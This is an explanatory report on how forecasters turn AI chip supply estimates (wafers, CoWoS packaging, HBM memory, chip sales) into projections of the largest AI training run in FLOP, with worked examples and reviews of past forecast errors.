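# From AI chip supply forecasts to the size of the largest training run

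## The chain of conversions and its units

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output fits the training data. A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters and learns from trillions of fragments of text, so training one takes thousands of AI chips weeks or months. AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one model, and the largest training run is the one that has used the most training compute up to a given date.

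The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large counts are usually written in the form 2e25, meaning a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about that many FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that supplies much of the data in this field.

Models with more training compute generally perform better, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes, so forecasters of AI progress want to know how large the largest run could be some years from now. Policymakers want the same number because anyone who sets a compute threshold needs some idea of how many models will cross it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 1e25 FLOP. For a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, Epoch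 AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first notable model to cross it, and extrapolated that around 30 would have done so by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The simplest forecast extends the past trend, which doesn't account for the limit on chip supply. By Epoch AI's figures, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs can grow faster than chip supply only for a while, by using a larger share of it or lasting longer.

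Chip supply is also visible early because companies plan chip factories, packaging lines and memory plants years ahead and tell investors about them. In 2024, Epoch AI could already cite plans by TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips, to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Developers mostly keep training runs secret. Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which gave a range of 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. In its model database, Epoch AI labels the least certain records "Speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction.

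### The formula

Forecasters get from chips to a training run by multiplying:

training compute = chips installed × developer share × run share × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × duration

*Chips installed* is the number of AI chips worldwide that are powered and working in data centers. It is lower than the number sold because chips take time to install. *Developer share* is the fraction of those chips that one AI developer can use, whether it owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI's share was around 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. *Run share* is the fraction of the developer's compute used for one training run while it lasts. The rest serves customers or runs experiments.

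Together, these three terms give a number of chips. The other three convert that number into an amount of computation. *Peak FLOP/s per chip* is the highest speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, in operations per second. *Utilization* is the fraction of that peak that goes to useful training work, which is reduced because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. *Duration* is the length of the run in seconds. The shares and the utilization have no unit, so multiplying chips by FLOP/s per chip and by seconds gives FLOP.

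Because the terms are multiplied together, a factor-of-two error in any one of them doubles or halves the answer. The result also depends on the date at which the stock of compute is measured. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by about 70% over a six-month run. Using the end-of-year stock for a run that began in January therefore inflates the result, even before any error in the terms that are harder to estimate.

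### FLOP, precision and the H100-equivalent

FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a speed, but they are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for both. Confusion about precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, is more serious. A chip can do more operations per second when it uses fewer bits per number, but it rounds more coarsely.

The standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in wide use in 2024. Its peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or about 1e15. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses this Nvidia figure to calculate its own efficiency. At 8 bits the same chip does about 2e15 FLOP/s. Both figures are for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers also advertise a higher "sparse" peak, but the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros in a set pattern, so it doesn't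 belong in this calculation.

A count of training compute weights 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. So if developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit training and utilization holds up, the largest run that a given fleet can do doubles. In 2024, Epoch AI expected training to switch to 8-bit by 2030, and noted that Inflection-2 had already used the format. A projection that uses a chip's 8-bit speed therefore relies on a forecast about engineering practice as well as a hardware specification.

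Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the fleet's peak speed at a stated precision by that of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, *AI Chip Users* uses their 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's 2024 study used 16-bit speed throughout, so H100e figures from the two sources are not strictly in the same unit.

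A case from that study shows how much this can matter. Amazon was reportedly about to offer clusters of up to 100,000 Trainium2 chips with a combined peak of 65e18 FLOP/s. Such a cluster amounted to about 66,000 H100e if the figure referred to 16-bit arithmetic, but about 33,000 if it referred to 8-bit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the chip supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids this problem by measuring chips by total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 comes out at about 15,800 at either precision.

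These versions all measure only peak arithmetic. Two fleets with the same H100e will train at different rates if their memory speed and networking differ. Dean switches to memory bandwidth when he discusses running models rather than training them.

The H100e count, the peak speed and the utilization figure all need to use the same precision. People tend to get this wrong with utilization, because a percentage doesn't look like it depends on precision.

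### A known run: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of July 2024, to test the last three terms. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, out of a cluster of about 24,000, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a utilization of 38% to 43% at 16-bit precision, depending on the stage of training. Epoch AI puts the duration at 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. In round numbers:

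16,000 chips × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.2e6 seconds ≈ 3.9e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure for the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8e25 FLOP. An independent calculation that doesn't involve chips gives the same result. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), and the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP.

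At Meta's typical speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days for 3.8e25 FLOP. The other five days presumably went to hardware faults and to the stage that ran on only 8,192 chips, which would explain the small gap between the two routes. Using the H100's 8-bit peak in the same calculation, with utilization still at 40%, would have given about 8e25 FLOP, twice the correct figure, and the mistake would not have been visible in the arithmetic.

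Meta's 3.8e25 covers pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Developers differ in how much compute they put into post-training, so anyone reporting training compute should say whether the figure includes it. By the usual definition, training compute also covers only the final version of the model. It excludes small-scale trials, the generation of synthetic data and models that are never released. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* stresses that the full cost of developing a model is much higher than that of the final run.

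In this example the number of chips was known. A forecaster who starts from world chip supply has to calculate it, which requires values for the first three terms. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2024 the world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100e, of which Meta had between 150,000 and 600,000. The midpoints of those ranges give the following retrospective reconstruction.

| Term | Llama 3.1 405B | Kind of number |
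|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | about 2.5 million H100e | modelled estimate, from shipments |
| Developer share | about 15% | modelled estimate |
| Run share | about 4% | derived from the rows above and the known chip count |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 989e12 at 16 bits | manufacturer's specification |
| Utilization | 38–43% | measured by Meta |
| Duration | 72 days | reported |

The figures in the top half of the table are less certain than those in the bottom half. Meta's share could have been anywhere from 4% to 40% if opposite ends of the ranges are combined, and the run share anywhere from 3% to 11%. The world total is also uncertain. Dean put it at 4 million H100e for the same date, above the top of Epoch AI's range. For Llama, these errors cancel because the three terms must multiply to 16,000 chips, but a future run has no known chip count to constrain them.

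### What supply allows and what developers choose

Llama 3.1 405B used between 0.5% and 1% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the largest run could use 26% of them, with an 80% range of 16% to 40%. The estimate is based on the best-supplied company holding a third of the stock and using 80% of its compute for training. At the same speed, utilization and duration as in the Llama calculation, 26% of 2.5 million chips would perform 1.6e27 FLOP, about 40 times the compute Meta used.

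The two figures are compatible because one is the largest run that supply would allow and the other is a run that somebody chose to do. Epoch AI said its study dealt with the first. It found that runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

The gap has been wide in practice. The same study estimated that a developer with a quarter of the 2 million H100s expected to ship in 2024 could do a training run of 6e27 FLOP in six months, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5e26 FLOP, a twelfth of that. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so developers may well have done larger runs in private, but if they haven't, lack of hardware isn't the reason. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can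 do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could do that many each month at 16-bit precision. At 2e25 FLOP per run, the site could have repeated Grok 4 in about five weeks.

Developers hold back from larger training runs partly because compute has other uses. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argues that a developer should be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. The article cites Grok 4 as a cautionary example. Its developer trained it on more data than was used for any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

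These choices enter the formula mostly through run share and duration, and to some degree through developer share, since a company can decide to rent more chips. The same formula gives a ceiling if run share is set to the most a developer could spare, and a forecast if it is set to the share developers have recently used. If a writer picks a value in between without saying so, readers can't tell which of the two the result is meant to be.

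Many disputes about supply-based forecasts concern the difference between a ceiling, the largest run the chip supply would allow, and the runs developers will actually do. Actual runs far below the ceiling do not refute it, since only a run above it could. Evidence that the chips will exist also does not show that anyone will use them to train one model. A regulator who wants to know how many models will cross a threshold needs a forecast of the runs developers will choose to do. The ceiling matters to someone worried about what a company or government could train if it gathered its chips for a single attempt.

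Even an upper limit depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. When Epoch AI assumed that TSMC would devote all its most advanced production lines to AI chips, rather than the fraction Epoch expected, the limit set by chip supply rose about tenfold.

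## From wafers, packaging and memory to finished chips

That tenfold figure assumes that packaging and memory keep pace with the extra logic production, since the logic dies are unusable without them. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, are the first of three scarce inputs to an AI chip. TSMC prints their circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across and cuts each wafer into dozens of dies. Its recent processes have names like 5 nm and 3 nm, with smaller numbers for newer processes.

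High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and feeds it data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it by stacking ordinary memory dies. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very dense wiring. Interposers also come on 300 mm wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month.

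### Three limits and the smallest of them

Each input sets its own limit on the number of chips:

logic limit = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

packaging limit = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

memory limit = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Yield is the fraction of units that work. Epoch AI puts die yield at 50% to 85% for advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies. It puts packaging yield at 95% to 99% for the most mature type of CoWoS. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the dies and memory in it.

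Wafers, packaging and memory each limit how many chips can be made, and the smallest limit sets output. If packaging allows a million chips and memory allows 800,000, the industry makes 800,000, and more packaging lines would not raise output. Stockpiles can let output exceed the limit for a quarter or two. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the part meant for AI chips.

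### From 70,000 CoWoS wafers to H100e

At the end of 2025, TSMC could package roughly 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, according to the analyst figures that Epoch AI uses. The number of chips those wafers yield depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates this size from the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each stack, and then calculates how many interposers fit on a round wafer with an unusable rim.

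The same method gives approximate values for two Nvidia chips. The performance and density figures that Dean quotes for the H100 imply a die of 814 mm². With room for three memory stacks on each side, the interposer measures about 35 by 50 mm, and about 28 fit on a wafer. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has two dies of about that size and eight stacks. It needs about 52 by 54 mm, so only about 16 fit. A packaging yield of 97% is reasonable for the H100. The B200 uses a newer type of CoWoS that Epoch AI models with a lower yield, taken here as 95%. One month of capacity then gives:

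H100: 70,000 × 28 × 0.97 ≈ 1.9 million chips = 1.9 million H100e

B200: 70,000 × 16 × 0.95 ≈ 1.06 million chips × 2.5 ≈ 2.7 million H100e

Dean puts the B200's peak 16-bit speed at 2.5 times the H100's. With a switch from the H100 to the B200, each wafer yields 44% fewer chips but 40% more computing power. Assuming the H100's 28 packages per wafer for the B200 would overstate that computing power by nearly 80%.

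In April 2025 Dean expected Nvidia's R200, the generation after the B200, to reach 6e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits with 1.2 times the B200's die area. If a fifth fewer packages fit on a wafer, the same 70,000 wafers would give about 5 million H100e.

Packages will keep growing. Chipmakers measure them in reticles, the largest area a machine can print in one step (858 mm²). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC has 5.5-reticle packages in mass production, with claimed yields above 98%, and expects to reach 14 reticles in 2028. Fewer than six packages of that size would fit on a wafer, so a forecast of wafers per month becomes less useful for predicting the number of chips. Dean avoids this problem by forecasting the total area of logic silicon and multiplying it by performance per unit of area.

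The packaging calculation is valid only if there is enough logic and memory, which can be checked for the same month. About 60 dies of 814 mm² fit on a logic wafer, and at a 70% yield, 42 of them work. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 640,000 5 nm-class wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 213,000 a month. For memory, it estimates that HBM sales that quarter were $11.2 billion, or $3.7 billion a month. It quotes $12 to $15 per gigabyte for an older generation of HBM, and newer HBM is unlikely to be cheaper. The B300, a later Blackwell chip with the same two-die layout, has 288 GB of memory, compared with 192 GB for the B200.

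| Monthly limit, if all supply went to one chip | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Packaging | 1.06 million | 1.06 million |
| Memory | 1.2–1.5 million | 0.8–1.0 million |
| Output | 1.06 million | 0.8–1.0 million |

These are illustrations, not estimates of actual output, since the factories supply many chips at once. But they show how easily the input that limits production can change. Packaging limits B200 production and memory limits B300 production, although the two chips differ little in their logic.

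### How Epoch AI measures the use of each input

Real production is a mix of chips, and Epoch AI has estimated the components used in each one. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes a quarterly series from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025 for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips.

To estimate consumption, Epoch AI starts with estimates of chips sold. It dates each chip's inputs to when factories used them, about ten weeks before the sale for logic and eight weeks for packaging and memory. It also adds chips that companies had made but not sold. Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and US export rules had earlier left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsellable H20s, a chip it designed for China. Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips by the wafers and memory each one needs.

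Epoch AI estimates the supply of each input from different evidence. TSMC publishes its revenue by process, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an assumed wafer price, around $20,000 at 3 nm, and scales up the result because TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. For HBM, it relies on Micron's statements that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The packaging figures have the weakest basis. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates, such as those in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*.

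Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Its detailed methodology gives slightly lower shares for the same year, at about 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Timing explains part of the difference. The first analysis compares 2025 chips with packaging capacity from about eight weeks earlier, when capacity was lower, so it divides by 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The detailed methodology implies a total of about 640,000. It also uses a shorter lag for logic and treats inventory differently.

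Both sets of figures support the conclusion that packaging and memory were the scarce inputs. AI chip designers bought only a tenth of the logic supply, so they could double their purchases by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They had almost nobody left to outbid for packaging or memory, because they already bought nine-tenths of each, and could grow only as fast as suppliers built new capacity.

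Epoch AI labels the remaining tenth "Other". It includes designers outside the four, idle capacity, stock held elsewhere and errors in the model, so it isn't necessarily spare. Annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones. In Epoch AI's 10,000 simulated draws for 2025, estimated CoWoS use almost never exceeded total supply, while estimated HBM use exceeded it in about 5% of draws.

Outside estimates of CoWoS wafer use mostly agree. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. They disagree more about Google, which Epoch AI puts at 51,000 wafers and JP Morgan at 70,000, though JP Morgan's figure is for Broadcom, Google's design partner, and may include other customers. Analysts may also draw on the same supply-chain rumours, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

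### The tightest input moves from packaging to memory

Packaging was the clear bottleneck in the winter of 2024–25. The four designers used an estimated 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded supply quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, although the last figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates Nvidia's inventory. One reason for the rise is that new chips carry far more memory: the H100 has 80 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. The other is that US export controls closed the Chinese market. Just before they did, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components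 Explorer* (2026). The extra demand raised memory's share of the four designers' component spending from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes from companies and the trade press. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported investors' estimates that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and that the gap would halve by the end of the year. But in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). By 15 October, TSMC was promising customers enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

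Packaging is still scarce enough for TSMC to consider charging more for it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that testing is also becoming a constraint. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

The memory makers describe a much worse shortage. On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its managers said customers want more than twice what it can supply, according to a Chinese account of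 the same call (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

Some customers have switched from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight, which SK Hynix's managers said on the call lets them build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. A chip designer would be unlikely to accept less memory per chip unless memory was limiting production. The switch is therefore more convincing evidence of a shortage than SK Hynix's statements about demand or the amount of memory customers request. SK Hynix has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, and buyers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need.

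The switch also shows that one term in the formula, memory per chip, is partly a choice. If the memory dies have the same capacity, going from twelve layers to eight cuts memory per chip by a third, so the same HBM supply is enough for 50% more chips. SK Hynix expects higher-capacity dies to offset a good part of the cut. A forecaster who holds memory per chip constant during a shortage will probably predict too few chips and too much memory in each.

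Logic may be the next bottleneck. In May 2026, Epoch AI described it as a softer constraint that would tighten as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to the 3 nm process. In October TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, but it won't start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

### How earlier capacity forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of packaging capacity is TSMC's May 2024 plan to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026, reported in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024). The forecast was too low, but by how much depends on the starting point. Capacity was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and growth of 60% a year from there gives 59,000 at the end of 2026. TrendForce's June 2026 report put capacity for the year at 120,000 to 140,000, more than twice as much.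 However, TSMC had already announced in 2023 that it would more than double capacity by the end of 2024. Starting from the roughly 37,500 wafers a month it had at the end of 2024, the same growth rate gives 96,000 at the end of 2026, about 26% below the midpoint of TrendForce's range.

Analysts with more recent information did no better. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. Six months later, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES expected 88,000, partly because it thought shipments of Nvidia's best chips would slow. But forecasts for 2025 were often too high. TechPowerUp and Wccftech reported predictions of 80,000 and 90,000, and the actual figure was about 70,000. Wccftech's figure for 2026 was about right.

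| Forecast of TSMC's CoWoS capacity | For | Wafers per month | Later estimate | Later estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechPowerUp | 2025 | 80,000 | about 70,000 | 0.9 |
| Wccftech | end of 2025 | 90,000 | about 70,000 | 0.8 |
| TSMC's 60% a year from end of 2024 | end of 2026 | 96,000 | about 130,000 | 1.4 |
| TrendForce | end of 2026 | 90,000 | about 130,000 | 1.4 |
| DIGITIMES | end of 2026 | 88,000 | about 130,000 | 1.5 |
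| Wccftech | 2026 | 130,000 | about 130,000 | 1.0 |

The 2026 values are estimates made before the year was over. Tom's Hardware cites a lower figure of just over 106,000 a month. This may be an average for the year, since TrendForce also reports an annual total of about 1.3 million wafers, or 108,000 a month. The total also depends on whether it includes TSMC's packaging partners, which according to TrendForce could add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

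Plans for packaging go out of date quickly because TSMC can change them within a year. According to equipment makers cited in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), TSMC raised its target for the end of 2026 from 110,000 wafers a month to more than 130,000. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, short enough for a large order to affect the following year's capacity. TSMC executive Cliff Hou said that by July 2026 the company's estimate of the equipment it would need for all its chipmaking had risen to 1.9 times the original.

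SK Hynix's forecast is harder to assess. In 2024 the company expected demand for HBM to grow by 60% a year in the medium to long term, which Epoch AI thought probably referred to revenue. By Micron's figures the market grew by 94% in 2025, so after one year the forecast was 18% too low. One year is a weak test of a long-term forecast, and later revenue will be a poor test too, because prices have risen steeply. SK Hynix's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, but it certainly didn't make four times as much memory.

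Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped (the rate at which they can read and write data) grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. But bandwidth per chip rises with each generation, so the number of chips grew more slowly. To count chips, a forecaster needs HBM supply in gigabytes, which the companies rarely publish.

In his April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean predicted that AI chip production, measured by silicon area, would grow 1.65-fold a year. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, then reduced that rate because more complex chips are harder to make. The assumed doubling was close for packaging capacity, which grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 and, according to mid-2026 estimates, is growing at about the same rate in 2026.

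The deduction looks too large. Epoch AI's estimate of the four designers' spending on logic wafers rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7.0 billion in 2025. Since its model holds wafer prices fixed, this means roughly 2.3 times as many wafers. Total CoWoS supply grew about 1.8-fold over the year. Dean forecast 1.65-fold growth in production, so the actual growth factor in 2025 was 10% to 40% higher than forecast, though some of the extra chips went into inventory. Measured in CoWoS wafers, the gap is about 30% by 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 range for growth in chip production, 30% to 100% a year, includes the packaging figure (about 80%) but not the logic figure (roughly 130%).

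Logic supply also grew faster than forecasters expected. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that leading-edge wafer production would grow by 5% to 20% a year. Its later component data imply about 50% growth in 2025, from 2.5 million wafers to 3.8 million. Some of this apparent growth may reflect rising wafer prices, which Epoch's method would count as extra wafers. Some probably came from production lines that had been partly idle.

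### How much error this step adds

A reasonable margin of error for a forecast one year ahead is about 30% in either direction. One-year forecasts for 2025 missed CoWoS capacity by up to about 30%, and even after a year is over, analysts' estimates of its capacity span 7% on either side of the middle. Converting to H100e adds little error one year ahead, because companies have already announced the chips they will make.

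Forecasts two years ahead should carry an error allowance of a factor of about 1.5. Most of the forecasts that missed for 2026 were too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, and the current forecasts for 2027 also disagree. Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month, Tom's Hardware cites a target of 227,000, and Eastmoney mentions hopes of up to 260,000 by the end of 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) also relays a figure of 260,000, but for the end of 2028.

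No forecast made since the AI boom began has yet run for five years, so the error at that distance has to be estimated by compounding annual growth rates. Production grows 3.7-fold in five years at 30% a year and 32-fold at 100% a year, which puts either end of Epoch AI's range about a factor of three from the middle. Future chip designs add more uncertainty. If performance per unit of area grows 1.2-fold or 1.5-fold a year, instead of the 1.35-fold that Dean assumed, the result changes by another factor of about 1.7 over five years. A total error of a factor of three to four in either direction is reasonable. These allowances are judgements based on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them as 90% ranges.

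The forecasts that proved too low were mostly of packaging, which is relatively quick to expand. According to TrendForce, CoWoS doesn't need the most expensive lithography machines, which cost over $150 million each. Memory makers have to build whole factories to expand, and SK Hynix warned in October that more investment doesn't automatically mean more supply, since newer kinds of memory take more resources to make. Raising TSMC's published packaging plans by a third would have improved most earlier forecasts for 2026. As long as memory is the tightest input, though, the same correction would raise the estimate of packaging capacity without raising the number of chips that can be made.

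## From chips sold to compute in operation

A forecast of future production has to be added to the existing stock of chips, but most makers don't publish how many they have sold. Of the six makers that Epoch AI tracks, only China's Cambricon reports unit sales every year, and its main AI chip made up about 0.3% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025. For the rest, Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, reported prices and occasional remarks by executives.

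### Revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts can split this revenue among chip models using comments on earnings calls, then divide each part by an estimated average price. Nvidia's compute revenue for the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services, which leaves about $99 billion. The table simplifies the calculation for that year and groups the H100 with the H200, an upgrade with more memory, under their generation name, Hopper.

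| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.2 million |
| B200 | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | 0.8 million |

Epoch AI's full quarter-by-quarter model gives about 2.6 million Hoppers for the same twelve months. The H20, the weakened chip for China, accounts for over a quarter of the chips in the table but less than 5% of the computing power, so unit sales alone are a poor guide to compute.

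Price is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI puts the price of a Hopper in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000, which implies 3.0 million chips at the low price and 2.3 million at the high one. Large buyers negotiate discounts that they don't disclose, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a partial check of Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, and its total in H100e is about 7% below Huang's. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices to get it, after fixing a software bug and finding that its Hopper count exceeded Huang's, according to its *Changelog*. The Blackwell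 figure, which is 15% below Huang's, is probably a better indication of accuracy.

An earlier, much cruder estimate by Epoch AI treated every Nvidia AI chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100. It found that Nvidia sold about 3 million H100e between the start of 2022 and July 2024, compared with about 2.9 million in the newer data. Both estimates start from the same revenue and use similar prices, so their agreement mainly shows that the exact mix of chips made little difference in those years.

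AMD's accounts are less helpful because they combine AI chips with ordinary server processors. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to estimate their share of the combined revenue. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates a share of 40% to 53%, or $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. This range does not include uncertainty about price.

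### Weaker evidence for Google and Amazon

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's accounts, since Google doesn't sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that custom processors made up about 65% of such revenue in one quarter. If that share held all year, custom processors brought in about $13 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

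Epoch AI also has to estimate the price per TPU. It adds up the cost of the logic, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies a profit margin for Broadcom of 50% to 65%. At a 50% margin the price is twice the production cost, and at 65% it is 2.9 times, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by over 40%. Epoch AI's median price estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while one research firm's estimate is $8,000.

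The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. By Epoch AI's figures, a million dollars bought about 73 H100e of the older TPUv5e or about 230 H100e of the TPUv6e. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves to each new model. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e.

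Amazon provides little information about sales of its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI first estimated them from the size of Amazon's data centers. In late January 2026 it estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips had been delivered in 2024 and 2025, and said it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". In March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, which removed about 0.7 million H100e.

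The Trainium2 correction was large for Amazon but only about 5% of the worldwide total of 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It roughly cancelled the TPU revision, although nobody could have relied on that.

### How wide the ranges are

Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They are narrowest for Nvidia, whose accounts are the most detailed. The examples below come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, which predates the Trainium2 correction.

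| Chips sold, third quarter of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
| Google TPUv6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 |
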